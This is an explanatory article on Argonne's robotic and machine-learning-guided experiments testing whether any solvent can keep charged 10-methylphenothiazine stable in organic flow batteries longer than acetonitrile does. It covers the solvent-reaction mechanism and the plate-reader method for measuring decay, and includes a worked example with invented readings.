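# Argonne's 6,000 Robotic Experiments on the Stability of Flow-Battery Chemicals

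## Flow batteries and the problem of keeping organic molecules charged

A redox flow battery is a rechargeable battery that stores charge in liquids, which sit in tanks and flow through a cell when the battery is in use. In organic flow batteries, carbon-based molecules carry the charge instead of metal ions. In January 2026 Argonne, a US Department of Energy laboratory outside Chicago, announced that its robots had run more than 6,000 experiments on the chemicals in these batteries in five months. Machine learning helped to choose the experiments. According to the press release, Argonne National Laboratory's *Autonomous discovery-driven Argonne study inspires paradigm shift in battery research*, the same work would have taken five to eight years by traditional methods. The chemists wanted to know whether a better solvent could make the charged molecules last much longer. Only three solvents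 clearly beat the usual one, which the team interprets as a sign of a basic limit on stability. Lily Robertson, Ilya Shkrob and four colleagues had already published the findings in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 2025.

### From the cell to the tanks and back

In a lithium-ion battery, the materials that hold the charge are part of the electrodes, sealed in one package. A flow battery keeps them in two tanks of liquid, one for the positive side and one for the negative. Pumps push each liquid through its own half of a cell, where it flows over an electrode. A membrane between the halves keeps the liquids apart but lets small ions through.

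To charge the battery, an outside source such as a wind farm pulls electrons out of the molecules on the positive side and drives them along a wire to the molecules on the negative side. Losing an electron is called oxidation and gaining one is called reduction, hence the term "redox". Ions cross the membrane at the same time, so neither liquid builds up a net charge. The pumps then return the liquids to the tanks, where they are stored until the grid needs power. To discharge the battery, the pumps send the liquids through the cell again, and the electrons flow back along the wire, supplying power to the grid.

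The cell therefore only converts energy, and the tanks only store it. Power depends on how fast the molecules can react, which depends on how much electrode the liquid touches. A more powerful battery therefore needs larger cells or more of them, which engineers combine in a stack. Energy depends on how many charged molecules the battery holds, so running for longer requires more liquid and bigger tanks. An operator who wants eight hours of supply instead of four can double the liquid and leave the stack unchanged. *Oxadiazole derivatives as stable anolytes for >3 V non-aqueous redox flow battery* (Jesse, Diaz Abad and colleagues, 2024) gives this freedom to size the two parts separately as a reason to consider flow batteries for long-duration storage.

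The larger a flow battery's tanks are relative to its cell, the longer a typical molecule must remain stable in its charged state before it is discharged.

### Water and organic solvents

The most advanced flow batteries dissolve vanadium in water. Vanadium is expensive, and these batteries hold only 25 to 30 watt-hours per litre, according to Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Kinetic Control over Disproportionation Stabilizes Wurster's Blue Catholyte*. Water is cheap and does not burn, but it limits the voltage. Above about 1.23 V, energy can go into splitting the water into hydrogen and oxygen. Jesse and colleagues note that cells without platinum electrodes can reach about 1.7 V, but that is still a low limit.

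Organic solvents withstand much higher voltages. Jesse and colleagues put the limit at more than 4 V, Fang and colleagues at up to 5 V, and Canter (2026), in *Organic redox batteries*, at up to 6 V. The spread is not very surprising, since the limit varies with the solvent, the salt and the electrode. A battery's voltage depends on the difference in redox potential between the molecules on its two sides, and working cells run well below what the liquid can withstand. The best cells that Jesse and colleagues built reached about 3 V.

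The energy a flow battery stores per litre is proportional to both its voltage and the concentration of its charge-carrying molecules. One mole of electrons amounts to about 26.8 ampere-hours. A litre of positive liquid and a litre of negative liquid, each with one mole of a molecule that can carry one electron's worth of charge, can together store 26.8 × 1.23, or about 33 watt-hours, at 1.23 V. That is 16 watt-hours per litre of liquid. At 3 V the figure is 40, but at half a mole per litre it falls to 20, and the 3 V battery loses most of its advantage. Laboratory tests often use far weaker solutions. Jesse and colleagues ran one of their flow cells with 0.0025 moles per litre of the molecule under test.

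Organic liquids also have drawbacks that water does not. *Triphasic Electrolytes for Membrane-Free High-Voltage Redox Flow Battery* (Gautam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists low conductivity, high flammability, high cost and a lack of suitable membranes, which lets the charge-carrying molecules leak from one side to the other. Builders of such batteries accept these drawbacks for the higher voltage, which is worthwhile only if the molecules can withstand that voltage for years.

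### What the liquid contains

Each liquid, or electrolyte, contains a solvent, a supporting salt and a molecule that carries charge. Chemists in this field call an organic molecule that carries charge a redoxmer. The one on the positive side is the catholyte and the one on the negative side is the anolyte, though both words can also mean the whole liquid. Argonne's experiments concern the catholyte. When a catholyte molecule gives up an electron during charging, it becomes a radical cation, a positively charged molecule with an unpaired electron.

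The supporting salt's ions carry current through the liquid and balance the charges that build up on the redoxmers, but the salt stores no energy. Salt and redoxmer compete for the same solvent molecules, which limits how much of either will dissolve. In *Automation-Accelerated Electrolyte Design Mitigates Solubility Competition between Redox-Active Molecules and Supporting Salts*, researchers from Argonne and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory mixed two solvents, one that favours the redoxmer and one that favours the salt. They dissolved about 3 moles per litre of each, compared with an earlier limit of 2 in acetonitrile alone.

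Acetonitrile, a common organic solvent with small molecules, is the default in this work. Kaur, Harris and colleagues (2020) chose it in *Quantifying Environmental Effects on the Solution and Solid-State Stability* because it withstands more than 5 V, flows easily and has a high permittivity, which helps keep charged particles apart in solution.

A good catholyte needs both a high oxidation potential and a stable charged form, and these requirements conflict. A high oxidation potential means that removing an electron takes a lot of energy, which the battery gets back on discharge. But a molecule that holds its electrons tightly becomes a strong oxidant once it has lost one, and it strongly attracts electrons from nearby molecules, which in a battery are mostly solvent. The loss also leaves an unpaired electron, which adds to the problem because most stable organic molecules have all their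 electrons in pairs. Robertson told Canter that redoxmers with high energy density and good electrochemical performance are also "very reactive". In *Comparative Study of Organic Radical Cation Stability and Coulombic Efficiency*, Attanayake, Suduwella and colleagues (2021) likewise write that charged forms are often less stable at extreme potentials.

A high oxidation potential makes a long life harder to achieve, but published measurements fit this trade of energy for endurance only loosely. Fang and colleagues made a radical cation with a half-life of 3,882 hours, or 162 days, one of the longest on record in solution. The half-life is the time in which half of the charged molecules lose their charge or react away. The cation's oxidation potential is roughly half a volt below that of the dialkoxyarenes, another family of catholytes. In *From machine learning to chemical insight*, Zhang,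 Robertson and colleagues (2026) found dialkoxyarene half-lives between 5.6 and 365 hours in the same kind of electrolyte. These results fit the expected trade, but a low potential doesn't guarantee a long life. Among the dialkoxyarenes, the molecule with the lowest potential had a half-life of only 23.7 hours, and the longest-lived one had a potential in the middle of the range.

### Losing the charge and losing the molecule

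A radical cation can be lost in two ways. The milder is self-discharge, in which it picks up an electron and turns back into the neutral molecule it was before charging. The redoxmer is intact and can be charged again, but Kaur and colleagues point out that the battery's efficiency suffers, since some of the charge that went in never comes out. In the worse case, the molecule breaks up or bonds to something else, and the battery permanently loses that part of its capacity.

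Even self-discharge causes some damage, because the charged molecule has to take an electron from another molecule. Zhang and colleagues argue that for dialkoxyarenes the likely donor is the solvent.

Because a battery both stores charge and cycles, chemists measure two kinds of endurance. Calendar life is how long a charged liquid keeps its charge in storage, usually measured by the half-life of the charged molecule. If the decay is exponential, the fraction still charged after a time *t* is 2 to the power −*t*/*t*½, where *t*½ is the half-life. A half-life of 26.5 hours then means losing 47% of the charge in a day. The daily loss is between 4% and 5% with a half-life of 365 hours, and about 0.4% with the 3,882 hours reported by Fang and colleagues. At that last rate, only a fifth of the charge would remain after a year.

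Cycle life is the number of times a battery can be charged and discharged before it loses a set share of its capacity. Zhang and colleagues set that share at 10% and measured both quantities for eleven dialkoxyarenes, which differ only in the two side groups attached to their oxygen atoms. Five of them show how much the two measures can differ.

| Side groups | Half-life of the charged form (hours) | Cycles to 10% capacity loss |
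|---|---|---|
| Methyl and methyl | 26.5 | 573 |
| Methyl and ethyl | 365.2 | 300 |
| Ethyl and ethyl | 208 | 337 |
| Methyl and isopropyl | 213.5 | 9 |
| Benzyl and benzyl | 19.5 | 3 |

The molecule with two methyl groups loses its charge quickly in storage, yet it cycles better than any of the others. Self-discharge explains much of this, because the charged molecules were mostly turning back into neutral ones that could be charged again. At the rate Zhang and colleagues used, a cycle takes roughly twenty minutes, so 573 cycles take about eight days, or seven half-lives of the charged form. More than 90% of the redoxmer was still there when the capacity had dropped by a tenth, whereas very little could have remained if every lost charge had meant a lost molecule.

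These cells failed when the voltage at the working electrode rose suddenly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a film of insoluble products on the electrode's surface. The side reaction they blame for the film affects at most a few per cent of the molecules, too few to show up in a storage test. Some cells recovered after one to three hours of rest, which is consistent with the film slowly dissolving. The charged forms of the benzyl compounds, by contrast, break down fast enough to shorten cell life and give poor results in storage tests.

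A molecule's half-life therefore does not reliably predict how long a battery will last. Calendar life is still an important constraint for grid storage, because the liquid may sit in the tank for hours or days between uses. Fell and Aziz (2022), in *Redox Flow*, report that calendar life, not cycle life, limits how long the molecules last in water-based organic flow batteries.

### The question about the solvent

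Chemists have usually tried to solve the problem by redesigning the redoxmer. Fang and colleagues, for example, started from a compound whose charged form had a half-life of 16.5 hours. They attached bulky groups to keep the charged molecules from getting close enough to react with one another, and chains to help the compound dissolve. The charged form of the final molecule had a half-life of 3,882 hours. A cell using it kept 94% of its capacity over 7,300 cycles in 90 days, with some maintenance during that time. This is a large improvement, but grid storage needs many years of stable operation.

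The solvent is the other obvious thing to change, and there was reason to think it mattered. *Radical Compatibility with Nonaqueous Electrolytes* (2015) describes a flow battery with organic molecules on both sides whose cycling stability depended greatly on the supporting electrolyte, because the charged radicals were more stable in some electrolytes than in others. Kaur and colleagues found that changing only the negative ion accompanying a charged phenothiazine, a relative of the molecule Argonne later used, affected its stability. The Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR) suggested changing the solvent and salt as a possible remedy for high-potential catholytes that discharged themselves or degraded.

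Acetonitrile also has practical drawbacks. Canter notes that other solvents might burn less easily or boil at higher temperatures. Evaporation causes problems even in the laboratory. When Fang and colleagues cycled a cell for 90 days, acetonitrile escaped through the seals and they had to keep topping it up.

Shkrob describes the field as having run into "an invisible stability barrier". The Argonne team set out to test whether the barrier was real by looking for a solvent that could greatly lengthen the life of the charged molecule. They used one redoxmer, 10-methylphenothiazine (MPT), and varied the solvent. If charged MPT lasted many times longer in some solvent than it does in acetonitrile, the barrier would look like a result of the field settling on one solvent too early. If very different solvents all failed, the cause would more likely be something they share. Testing a handful of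 solvents could not distinguish these possibilities, and Argonne National Laboratory estimates that a wide enough search by hand would have taken years of coordinated work around the world.

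## How a charged molecule reacts with its solvent

MPT is a phenothiazine, a type of molecule whose core is three rings in a row. The outer two are benzene rings, and a nitrogen atom and a sulfur atom link them to form the middle ring. In MPT, a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) is attached to the nitrogen. Two well-studied relatives differ from MPT only in that group. N-ethylphenothiazine (EPT) has one more carbon there, and MEEPT has a longer chain with two oxygen atoms.

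Charging removes one electron from the cloud that extends over the rings, the nitrogen and the sulfur. This leaves a positive charge and an unpaired electron spread over the same region, which makes the radical cation much less reactive than it would be if both were on a single atom. Part of each is on the sulfur, where the slow reaction with the solvent alters the molecule.

### Why the team chose MPT

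Robertson told Canter that MPT is easy to make in high yield. Milshtein, Kaur and colleagues (2016), in *High current density, long duration cycling of soluble organic active species*, had made MEEPT in a single step from phenothiazine, a cheap commercial chemical. They replaced the hydrogen on the nitrogen with the side chain. The same reaction with a methyl group gives MPT.

She also pointed to the strong colour of the radical cation. When Kaur and colleagues oxidised MEEPT, the pale yellow solution turned dark orange. Milshtein and colleagues found nearly identical spectra for EPT, MEEPT and a third relative, with the strongest visible absorption at 514 nanometres, in the green. The group on the nitrogen evidently has little effect on the colour, so charged MPT should absorb at about the same wavelengths. The colour fades as the molecules lose their charge, and Argonne's robots used this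 fading to measure decay.

Robertson's remaining reason was that chemists already knew the molecule was stable. Its relative EPT lasts a long time as an additive that protects lithium-ion batteries from overcharging, a role in which it repeatedly gains and loses an electron. Milshtein and colleagues ran a flow cell with MEEPT, another relative, for 100 cycles and detected no loss of capacity.

A stable molecule was also well suited to comparing solvents. If the radical cation fell apart by itself within hours, it would do so in almost any solvent, and the comparison would reveal very little.

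### What earlier work on MEEPT had found

Kaur and colleagues found that the charged form of MEEPT, a phenothiazine, is more stable with some negative ions than with others. They made crystals of the charged form with four different ions and left some of them in vials on an open bench for three weeks, and none of these changed noticeably. But the same compounds faded in acetonitrile. The chemists dissolved each one at 0.01 moles per litre and measured the colour every week for seven weeks.

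| Negative ion | Colour lost after seven weeks | Half-life this implies, if the decay is exponential (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrafluoroborate | 88% | 16 |
| Perchlorate | 69% | 29 |
| Hexafluorophosphate | 32% | 88 |
| TFSI, a large ion containing fluorine and sulfur | 20% | 152 |

The implied half-lives differ almost tenfold, although the solvent and the radical cation were the same throughout. The way the chemists made the salts doesn't explain the difference. They used one oxidant for the tetrafluoroborate and hexafluorophosphate salts and another for the perchlorate and TFSI salts, but the half-lives differ widely within each pair. In a much faster test, a spinning electrode charged the molecules and a ring around it measured how many were still charged moments later. TFSI again came first and hexafluorophosphate second, but the other two swapped places.

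Kaur and colleagues wrote that they did not understand what caused these differences. A negative ion might pair closely with the cation and change what can get near it, or it might itself react or bring in impurities. The ranking was also different without a solvent. When the chemists heated the dry salts overnight, the perchlorate survived 90 °C, but the hexafluorophosphate, one of the better salts in solution, survived only 50 °C. JCESR concluded from this work that stability tests should match the conditions of the intended use. A fair comparison of solvents needs the same negative ion throughout, since the choice of ion can change the lifetime by a factor of ten.

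The exact numbers warrant some caution because the seals on the small glass cells used for such measurements can loosen over time, letting solvent evaporate and distorting the reading (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the path to autonomy*).

Kaur and colleagues also looked at what the charged molecules had turned into. After seven weeks, the tetrafluoroborate solution contained mostly neutral MEEPT, and only about 10% had decomposed. Since 88% of the colour had gone, nearly nine in ten of the molecules that lost their charge must have survived intact. They had mainly self-discharged by taking electrons from something in the liquid, but in 2020 the chemists did not know what it was.

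Impurities were one possible cause of the colour loss. Over three hours, a solution with 0.1 millimoles per litre of charged MEEPT lost 18% of its colour, and one with 0.5 millimoles per litre lost 3%. Both losses correspond to almost the same amount of material, 0.018 and 0.015 millimoles per litre, as expected if a small, fixed quantity of some contaminant reacts until it runs out. About one contaminant molecule per million molecules of acetonitrile would be enough. JCESR reports the same effect of trace impurities in a comparison of several charged catholytes.

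The two MEEPT studies support the same conclusion. Milshtein and colleagues dissolved the same tetrafluoroborate salt in acetonitrile at a similar concentration, and their solution lost less than 5% of its colour in a day. The weakest solution that Kaur and colleagues tested decayed at least 30 times as fast. Acetonitrile molecules are all the same, so something else in the liquid must have differed. Water does not seem to be responsible, at least over short times, because adding up to 5,000 parts per million had no effect in the spinning-electrode test.

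But the contaminant that acted within hours cannot account for the seven-week result, because the tetrafluoroborate solution lost 8.8 millimoles per litre, nearly 500 times as much as the weak solutions did. A slower-acting contaminant could still be responsible. The obvious alternative is the salt or the solvent, since both are present in large amounts.

### What the charged MPT did to the solvent

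According to Argonne National Laboratory, before testing solvents in bulk, the team set out to find which reactions limit the life of the charged molecules. To do this, the chemists mixed charged MPT with solvents and followed the mixtures by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. An NMR instrument places a sample in a strong magnetic field and measures the radio frequencies that its atomic nuclei absorb, in this case hydrogen nuclei. Each nucleus's frequency shifts slightly with its chemical surroundings, so every compound produces its own pattern of lines, and the strength of the lines shows how much of the compound is present.

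Robertson and colleagues explain that when the charged redoxmer is a radical cation, neither it nor its neutral form gives usable lines while more than a trace of the charged form remains. Unpaired electrons disturb the signal, and electrons hop between the two forms too quickly. Reaction products in which all the electrons are paired still show up, and the chemists needed to see those products. The lines of one product also drifted as the radical cations disappeared, so the team could indirectly track how fast they decayed.

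The team compared a small benchtop NMR instrument that had a robotic sample changer with a much more powerful one that was available only at weekends, and the two showed similar trends. The benchtop instrument could not separate the lines from the hydrogens on the rings, so the team used it to track the other hydrogens. Even those lines overlapped and shifted, and interpreting them took too much human judgement for an automated search. NMR was useful for working out the mechanism in a few samples, but the team needed a simpler method for hundreds of solvents.

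Robertson said in the announcement that the charged MPT was "fragmenting the solvent molecules and getting neutralized", so the solvent was a reactant. The announcement does not identify the fragments or the solvents the team examined by NMR.

### From radical cation to sulfonium ion and back

In acetonitrile, the radical cation must lose its charge through a reaction that breaks and forms chemical bonds, because it can't simply pull an electron out of a solvent molecule. MEEPT loses an electron at about 0.3 V relative to the iron compound ferrocene, and MPT should be close to that. Acetonitrile loses an electron only at a potential more than 2 V higher. At room temperature, a gap of 2 V makes the transfer unfavourable by a factor of about 10³⁴, so it would never happen on any timescale that matters to a battery.

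Zhang, Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues summarised that route in June 2026. In the slowest reactions of the charged phenothiazine, a bond in the solvent breaks by homolysis, with each fragment keeping one of the bond's two electrons. The reaction produces a sulfonium ion, in which a positively charged sulfur atom is bonded to three carbon groups. Some of these ions later decay back to the parent molecule, neutral MPT. The reaction occurs in acetonitrile and other solvents.

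The sulfur in neutral MPT is bonded to two carbons, one in each outer ring. The radical cation has an unpaired electron, and so does a solvent fragment formed by homolysis. If the fragment attaches to the sulfur, these two electrons pair to form a bond, and the fragment becomes the sulfur's third carbon group. The product keeps the positive charge but has no unpaired electron.

Zhang and colleagues don't write out equations for these steps. If the bond that breaks is one between carbon and hydrogen, the simplest balanced version would be:

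2 MPT•⁺ + R–H → MPT–R⁺ + MPT + H⁺

Here R–H is a solvent molecule, R is everything in it except one hydrogen atom, and the dot marks an unpaired electron. One radical cation ends up bonded to R as a sulfonium ion. The other accepts the hydrogen atom, releases it as a positively charged hydrogen ion and is left as neutral MPT. The return to the parent would then be:

MPT–R⁺ → MPT + R⁺

The positive fragment R⁺ would soon bond to another molecule in the liquid, perhaps a solvent molecule. Together, the two steps turn two charged MPT molecules into neutral ones and remove two electrons from a solvent molecule. The overall result looks like self-discharge, even though no electron moved directly from the solvent to the MPT.

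The battery loses the charge once the sulfonium ion forms. The ion is still positive, but it has no unpaired electron and can't accept an electron at the normal voltage to become MPT. The redoxmer can't be used again until R leaves, and only some of it recovers. The reaction therefore causes both self-discharge and a smaller, permanent loss of redoxmer. That would fit the seven-week MEEPT solution, in which a large share of the molecules were intact and 10% had decomposed, although nobody has shown that MEEPT reacts this way.

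Zhang and colleagues speculate that dialkoxyarenes go through a similar cycle, with oxygen in place of sulfur. If they are right, the mechanism would apply well beyond phenothiazines.

### Hydrogen abstraction and the strength of acetonitrile

In many solvents, the easiest bond to break in this way is between carbon and hydrogen. In hydrogen abstraction, a reactive molecule pulls a whole hydrogen atom (a proton and an electron) off another molecule. This leaves an unpaired electron on the carbon, which then readily bonds to something else, such as the sulfur of a radical cation.

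How easily a charged molecule can remove a hydrogen atom from the solvent depends on the hydrogen's position. A neighbouring oxygen atom, as in ethers, usually makes the hydrogen easier to remove because it helps stabilise the carbon left behind. Each additional hydrogen also gives the reaction another place to start. Robertson told Canter that the most stable solvents in the Argonne tests had few sites for hydrogen abstraction.

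Acetonitrile has only one such site. Its molecule is a methyl group attached to a carbon triple-bonded to a nitrogen, so all three hydrogens are on the same carbon. Robertson attributes its exceptional stability to homolysis being energetically unfavourable. The strength of the carbon–hydrogen bond is probably not the whole explanation, because at about 400 kilojoules per mole it is fairly ordinary. The carbon–nitrogen group also draws electrons away from the methyl group, and a radical cation, which is itself short of electrons, reacts less readily with an electron-poor bond.

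Milshtein and colleagues found an early hint that stability differs between solvents. Charged EPT, MEEPT and a third phenothiazine lost less than 5% of their colour in a day in acetonitrile but about 15% in propylene carbonate, a common solvent in lithium batteries. Propylene carbonate has six hydrogens, three of them on carbons next to an oxygen. The result fits hydrogen abstraction, but the solutions were very dilute, and the researchers warned that trace impurities might have contributed.

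Acetonitrile is only relatively resistant, and on the negative side of the battery it can lose hydrogen for a different reason. *Supra-3‑V Nonaqueous Redox-Flow Batteries Based on Simple Terephthalonitrile Anolytes* describes a negatively charged redoxmer that removes a proton from acetonitrile. The rest of the solvent molecule then adds to a neutral redoxmer and ruins it. Attaching bulky side chains to the redoxmer slowed the damage.

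### A reaction partner that never runs out

The identity of the reaction partner matters because each one has to be dealt with differently. A chemist can remove an impurity by purifying the liquid, or wait until it is used up. Bulky side groups can keep charged molecules from reacting with each other. The salt is easy to replace. But a redoxmer has to be dissolved in a solvent, which always surrounds it.

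A litre of acetonitrile contains about 19 moles. At a redoxmer concentration of 0.01 moles per litre, there are roughly 1,900 solvent molecules for every charged one. The solvent's concentration hardly changes as the reaction proceeds, so the rate depends only on how many charged molecules are left:

rate = *k* × [solvent] × [MPT•⁺]

Because *k* and [solvent] are constant, the decay is exponential, with a half-life of 0.693 / (*k* × [solvent]). Diluting the redoxmer doesn't lengthen the half-life, since each charged molecule still has as many solvent molecules around it.

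With so many solvent molecules to react with, a charged molecule can last long only if each reaction is very unlikely. For a half-life of 1,000 hours in acetonitrile, *k* must be about 10⁻⁸ litres per mole per second. Molecules in this liquid meet at a rate about 10¹⁸ times higher, so only about one encounter in 10¹⁸ can lead to a reaction. This requires an energy barrier of roughly 120 kilojoules per mole. Breaking a carbon–hydrogen bond without forming another takes more than three times as much energy, so even a reaction this slow depends on the radical cation forming a new bond as the old one breaks.

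Reaction with the solvent may be the physical cause of Shkrob's "invisible stability barrier". Almost every organic solvent contains bonds that a radical cation can help to break, and a redesigned redoxmer still has to be dissolved in one of those solvents. After the robotic tests, Shkrob said that "most solvents followed similar degradation pathways". The colour measurements give rates but do not identify products, so this statement is presumably based on NMR work with fewer solvents.

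The outcome was still uncertain before the experiments. At room temperature, raising the barrier by 6 kilojoules per mole makes the half-life ten times longer. Carbon–hydrogen bond strengths vary by several times that amount among common organic molecules, and some solvents contain no hydrogen. If even part of such a difference carried over to the barrier, the right solvent could have kept MPT charged for years.

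## The robotic laboratory and how it measured decay

To find out whether any solvent could do much better than acetonitrile, the Argonne team had to measure very slow reactions in many liquids. A robot can start hundreds of these reactions at about the same time and measure each one repeatedly.

### The RAPID-200 laboratory

The team worked in RAPID-200 (Robotic Autonomous Platforms for Innovative Discovery), one of several automated laboratories on Argonne's campus. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Autonomous Discovery*, RAPID-200 is used for chemistry and materials research, and its sister laboratories are used to study bioactive compounds and proteins.

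Shkrob explains in Argonne National Laboratory's *Q&A with chemist Ilya Shkrob on autonomous discovery at Argonne* that many automated laboratories screen for results that appear immediately. He and his colleagues built RAPID-200 to follow samples for hours, days or weeks, which suits the slow decay of flow-battery molecules.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery* describes a roughly classroom-sized room with a control station of six monitors. A robot arm on a motorised rail carries solutions to the measuring instruments. On the day of the visit, the arm was making and testing membranes, so the flow-battery work may have used different equipment. Engineers first rehearse each procedure with water or another harmless liquid in a separate workshop, the Rapid Prototyping Lab.

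### From the bottle to the plate reader

A sample starts as two liquids, a solution of charged MPT and the solvent under test. Chemists can make the charged form in several ways, and Argonne's announcement does not specify how the team did it. Kaur and colleagues made two of their MEEPT salts with nitrosonium compounds, which take an electron from the molecule and turn into nitric oxide gas. The gas escapes, so no spent oxidant remains to react with the product later. Zhang and colleagues used an electric current to charge their dialkoxyarenes in the same electrolyte where they then measured the decay.

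Oxygen and moisture would spoil the samples, so the team put a liquid-handling robot inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber that keeps out air. The robot mixed measured amounts of the two liquids and dispensed the mixtures into plastic or glass plates with 384 small wells each. A standard 384-well plate is a little smaller than a paperback, and each well holds around a tenth of a millilitre or less.

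The plates then went to one of two plate readers, which shine light through each well in turn and measure how much passes through. Repeating this over hours or days gives a separate decay curve for every well. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues measured half-lives by sealing each sample in a glass tube and counting its unpaired electrons by spin resonance. That method does not depend on colour, but the spectrometer can measure only one sample at a time.

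Chemists still drew up the list of candidate solvents, interpreted the NMR spectra and decided what the robot should measure, and somebody had to supply it with clean solvents and charged MPT. The announcement does not mention who or what carried the plates to the readers. Shkrob says that a truly autonomous laboratory must run for days without human intervention, and he speaks of this as something his team has yet to achieve. He also considers logistics one of the hardest parts, because testing 10,000 materials means preparing and tracking 10,000 samples.

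### From fading colour to a half-life

A plate reader reports absorbance, *A*, which is the base-ten logarithm of the light going in divided by the light coming out. At an absorbance of 1, a tenth of the light gets through, and at 2 only a hundredth. Absorbance is useful because it is proportional to concentration:

*A* = *εcl*

Here *c* is the concentration of the coloured molecule, *l* is the distance the light travels through the liquid, and *ε* is a constant that describes how strongly the molecule absorbs light at the chosen wavelength. Doubling the concentration of charged MPT doubles the absorbance.

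This becomes unreliable when the solution is so dark that hardly any light reaches the detector. For their stronger MEEPT solutions, Kaur and colleagues switched from glass cells one centimetre wide to cells one millimetre wide. Another option is to measure at a wavelength where the molecule absorbs less. Charged phenothiazines absorb strongly in the green and more weakly near 695, 770 and 860 nanometres. Argonne's announcement gives neither the wavelength used nor the concentration of MPT.

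Since charged MPT decays exponentially when the solvent is in large excess, the absorbance does too, from its starting value *A*₀:

*A* = *A*₀ e^(−*k*[S]*t*)

The natural logarithm of *A* therefore falls linearly over time with a slope of −*k*[S], where [S] is the solvent's concentration and the rate constant *k* describes how reactive the solvent is towards charged MPT. The slope gives the half-life, ln 2 / (*k*[S]).

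Neither *ε* nor *l* appears in the result, because both affect every reading of a well by the same factor. The exact starting amount of MPT also drops out, so if the robot dispenses slightly too little, the well is paler but how fast it fades does not change. An error in the amount of solvent does change the result, because the rate depends on [S].

The following readings are invented to show the calculation. Suppose a well contains charged MPT and 0.5 moles per litre of some solvent, with acetonitrile making up the rest. An identical well without MPT has an absorbance of 0.040, which comes from the plate and the liquid.

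| Time (hours) | Reading | Reading minus 0.040 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.840 | 0.800 | −0.223 |
| 24 | 0.680 | 0.640 | −0.446 |
| 48 | 0.552 | 0.512 | −0.669 |
| 72 | 0.450 | 0.410 | −0.892 |

The logarithm falls by 0.223 a day, or 0.0093 an hour. The half-life is 0.693 / 0.0093, or about 75 hours.

Some of that decay would have happened without the test solvent. Suppose that a comparison well with only acetonitrile and charged MPT loses 2% of its colour a day, which is a rate of 0.00084 an hour and a half-life of 823 hours. The test solvent accounts for the rest of the decay rate, about 0.0085 an hour. Dividing by 0.5 moles per litre gives *k* = 0.017 litres per mole per hour.

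### Why the tests started with dilute solvent

According to Argonne National Laboratory, the team first mixed charged MPT with low concentrations of many solvents and compared the reaction rates with the rate in a baseline solvent. It then tested the slower-reacting solvents at high concentrations, with and without a liquid salt. Canter counts three steps, presumably the dilute test and the two concentrated ones.

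The invented solvent shows why this order makes sense. The pure solvent might contain about 10 moles per litre, which would give charged MPT a half-life of only four hours. With a solvent a hundred times as reactive, half the colour would be gone in two and a half minutes, perhaps before the robot had finished filling the plate. Dilution slows such reactions enough to measure them. It also uses less of each solvent and keeps the liquid in every well mostly the same, so differences between wells come mainly from the small part that varies.

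Dilute tests are much worse at picking out good solvents. A solvent one hundredth as reactive as the invented one would cut the half-life only from 823 hours to about 750, a difference that is easy to lose in the noise. If a solvent did not react with charged MPT at all, adding half a mole per litre would replace about 5% of the acetonitrile and lengthen the half-life by roughly 5%. The dilute stage can therefore reject bad solvents, but it can't show that one is better than acetonitrile. (This assumes that acetonitrile made up the rest of the mixture. It is the obvious choice, though the announcement does not name the liquid.)

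At high concentration the test solvent does most of the reacting, so differences between slow-reacting solvents become visible. The solvent that was one hundredth as reactive would give a half-life of about 410 hours, half that of acetonitrile. The concentrated test also checks the formula's assumption that *k* stays the same as [S] rises. That assumption may be wrong, because a test solvent that replaces most of the acetonitrile changes how well the liquid separates positive and negative ions, and this could change the reaction itself.

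Adding salt makes the test more like a working battery, and the MEEPT work had shown how much the negative ion can matter. If a solvent did well only without salt, the chemists would know that the salt was involved. A liquid salt also suits a robot that dispenses liquids, since nobody has to weigh out and dissolve a powder for every well. The announcement does not name the salt.

### What could distort the rates

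Impurities are probably the most serious problem, especially in weak solutions like the MEEPT ones that faded within hours. Kaur and colleagues therefore chose 10 millimoles per litre for their long tests, a strength at which the solution lost only about 1% of its colour in three hours. If the concentration is too high, the solution becomes too dark to read and charged molecules start to react with one another. Fang and colleagues saw the half-life of one radical cation fall from 12 hours to less than one when they made the solution far more concentrated.

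Another remedy is to separate the effect of impurities mathematically. Zhang and colleagues fitted each decay curve with two exponentials, one fast and one slow. They attributed the fast part to impurities and took the half-life of the slow part as the molecule's natural lifetime. Two runs of one molecule provide some support for this. The fast decay differed between them, as expected if the amount of contaminant varied, while the slow decay was identical.

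The method is less convincing when the fast part dominates. For the dialkoxyarene with two methyl groups, the fast part made up 80% of the signal and had a half-life of 5.9 hours. The natural half-life of 26.5 hours comes from the remaining 20%, and the whole solution lost half its charge in about seven and a half hours. If each contaminant molecule neutralised one charged molecule, the liquid must have contained about 16 millimoles per litre of contaminant, or 3% of the amount of salt. That seems like a lot for a dry electrolyte, so something else may have contributed to the fast decay.

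In Argonne's screening, impurities could also come from the test solvents themselves. A solvent that is 99% pure, at half a mole per litre, may bring in about 5 millimoles per litre of impurities. If the well contains less than one millimole per litre of charged MPT, a reactive impurity might never run out. The colour would then fade along a clean exponential curve, and a fit with two exponentials would not reveal the problem. Changing the amount of solvent would not help either, because the amount of impurity would change with it. The chemists would have to purify the solvent or buy it from another supplier.

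An impurity that reacts with charged MPT makes a solvent look less stable than it is, and few impurities would have the opposite effect. This kind of screen is therefore more likely to miss a stable solvent than to pass an unstable one.

At room temperature, warming a reaction with an energy barrier of 120 kilojoules per mole by one degree speeds it up by about 18%, and warming it by five degrees more than doubles its rate. A plate reader's lamp and electronics can easily warm a plate by a few degrees. Comparing each solvent with a baseline on the same plate removes most of the resulting error, provided the plate is evenly warm.

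Evaporation is a common problem with acetonitrile, but it affects absorbance less in a plate than in a glass cell. Light passes through a well from top to bottom, so *l* is the depth of the liquid. If a tenth of the liquid evaporates from a straight-sided well, the concentration rises and the depth falls by the same factor, so the absorbance hardly changes. Evaporation can still change the proportions of the mixture, and therefore the rate. Some organic solvents also soften polystyrene, a common plate material. A clouded well blocks light and can hide the fading. The announcement does not discuss the plate material, any seals or the temperature.

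The slowest reactions are hard to measure simply because the absorbance changes so little. The invented comparison well has a half-life of 823 hours. If each reading is uncertain by 0.005, then after one day the absorbance has dropped by only 0.016, and the calculated rate is uncertain by more than 40%. After ten days the drop is about 0.15 and the uncertainty is 5%. Taking many readings during the first day would reduce the effect of random noise, but it would not correct for a lamp that slowly dims.

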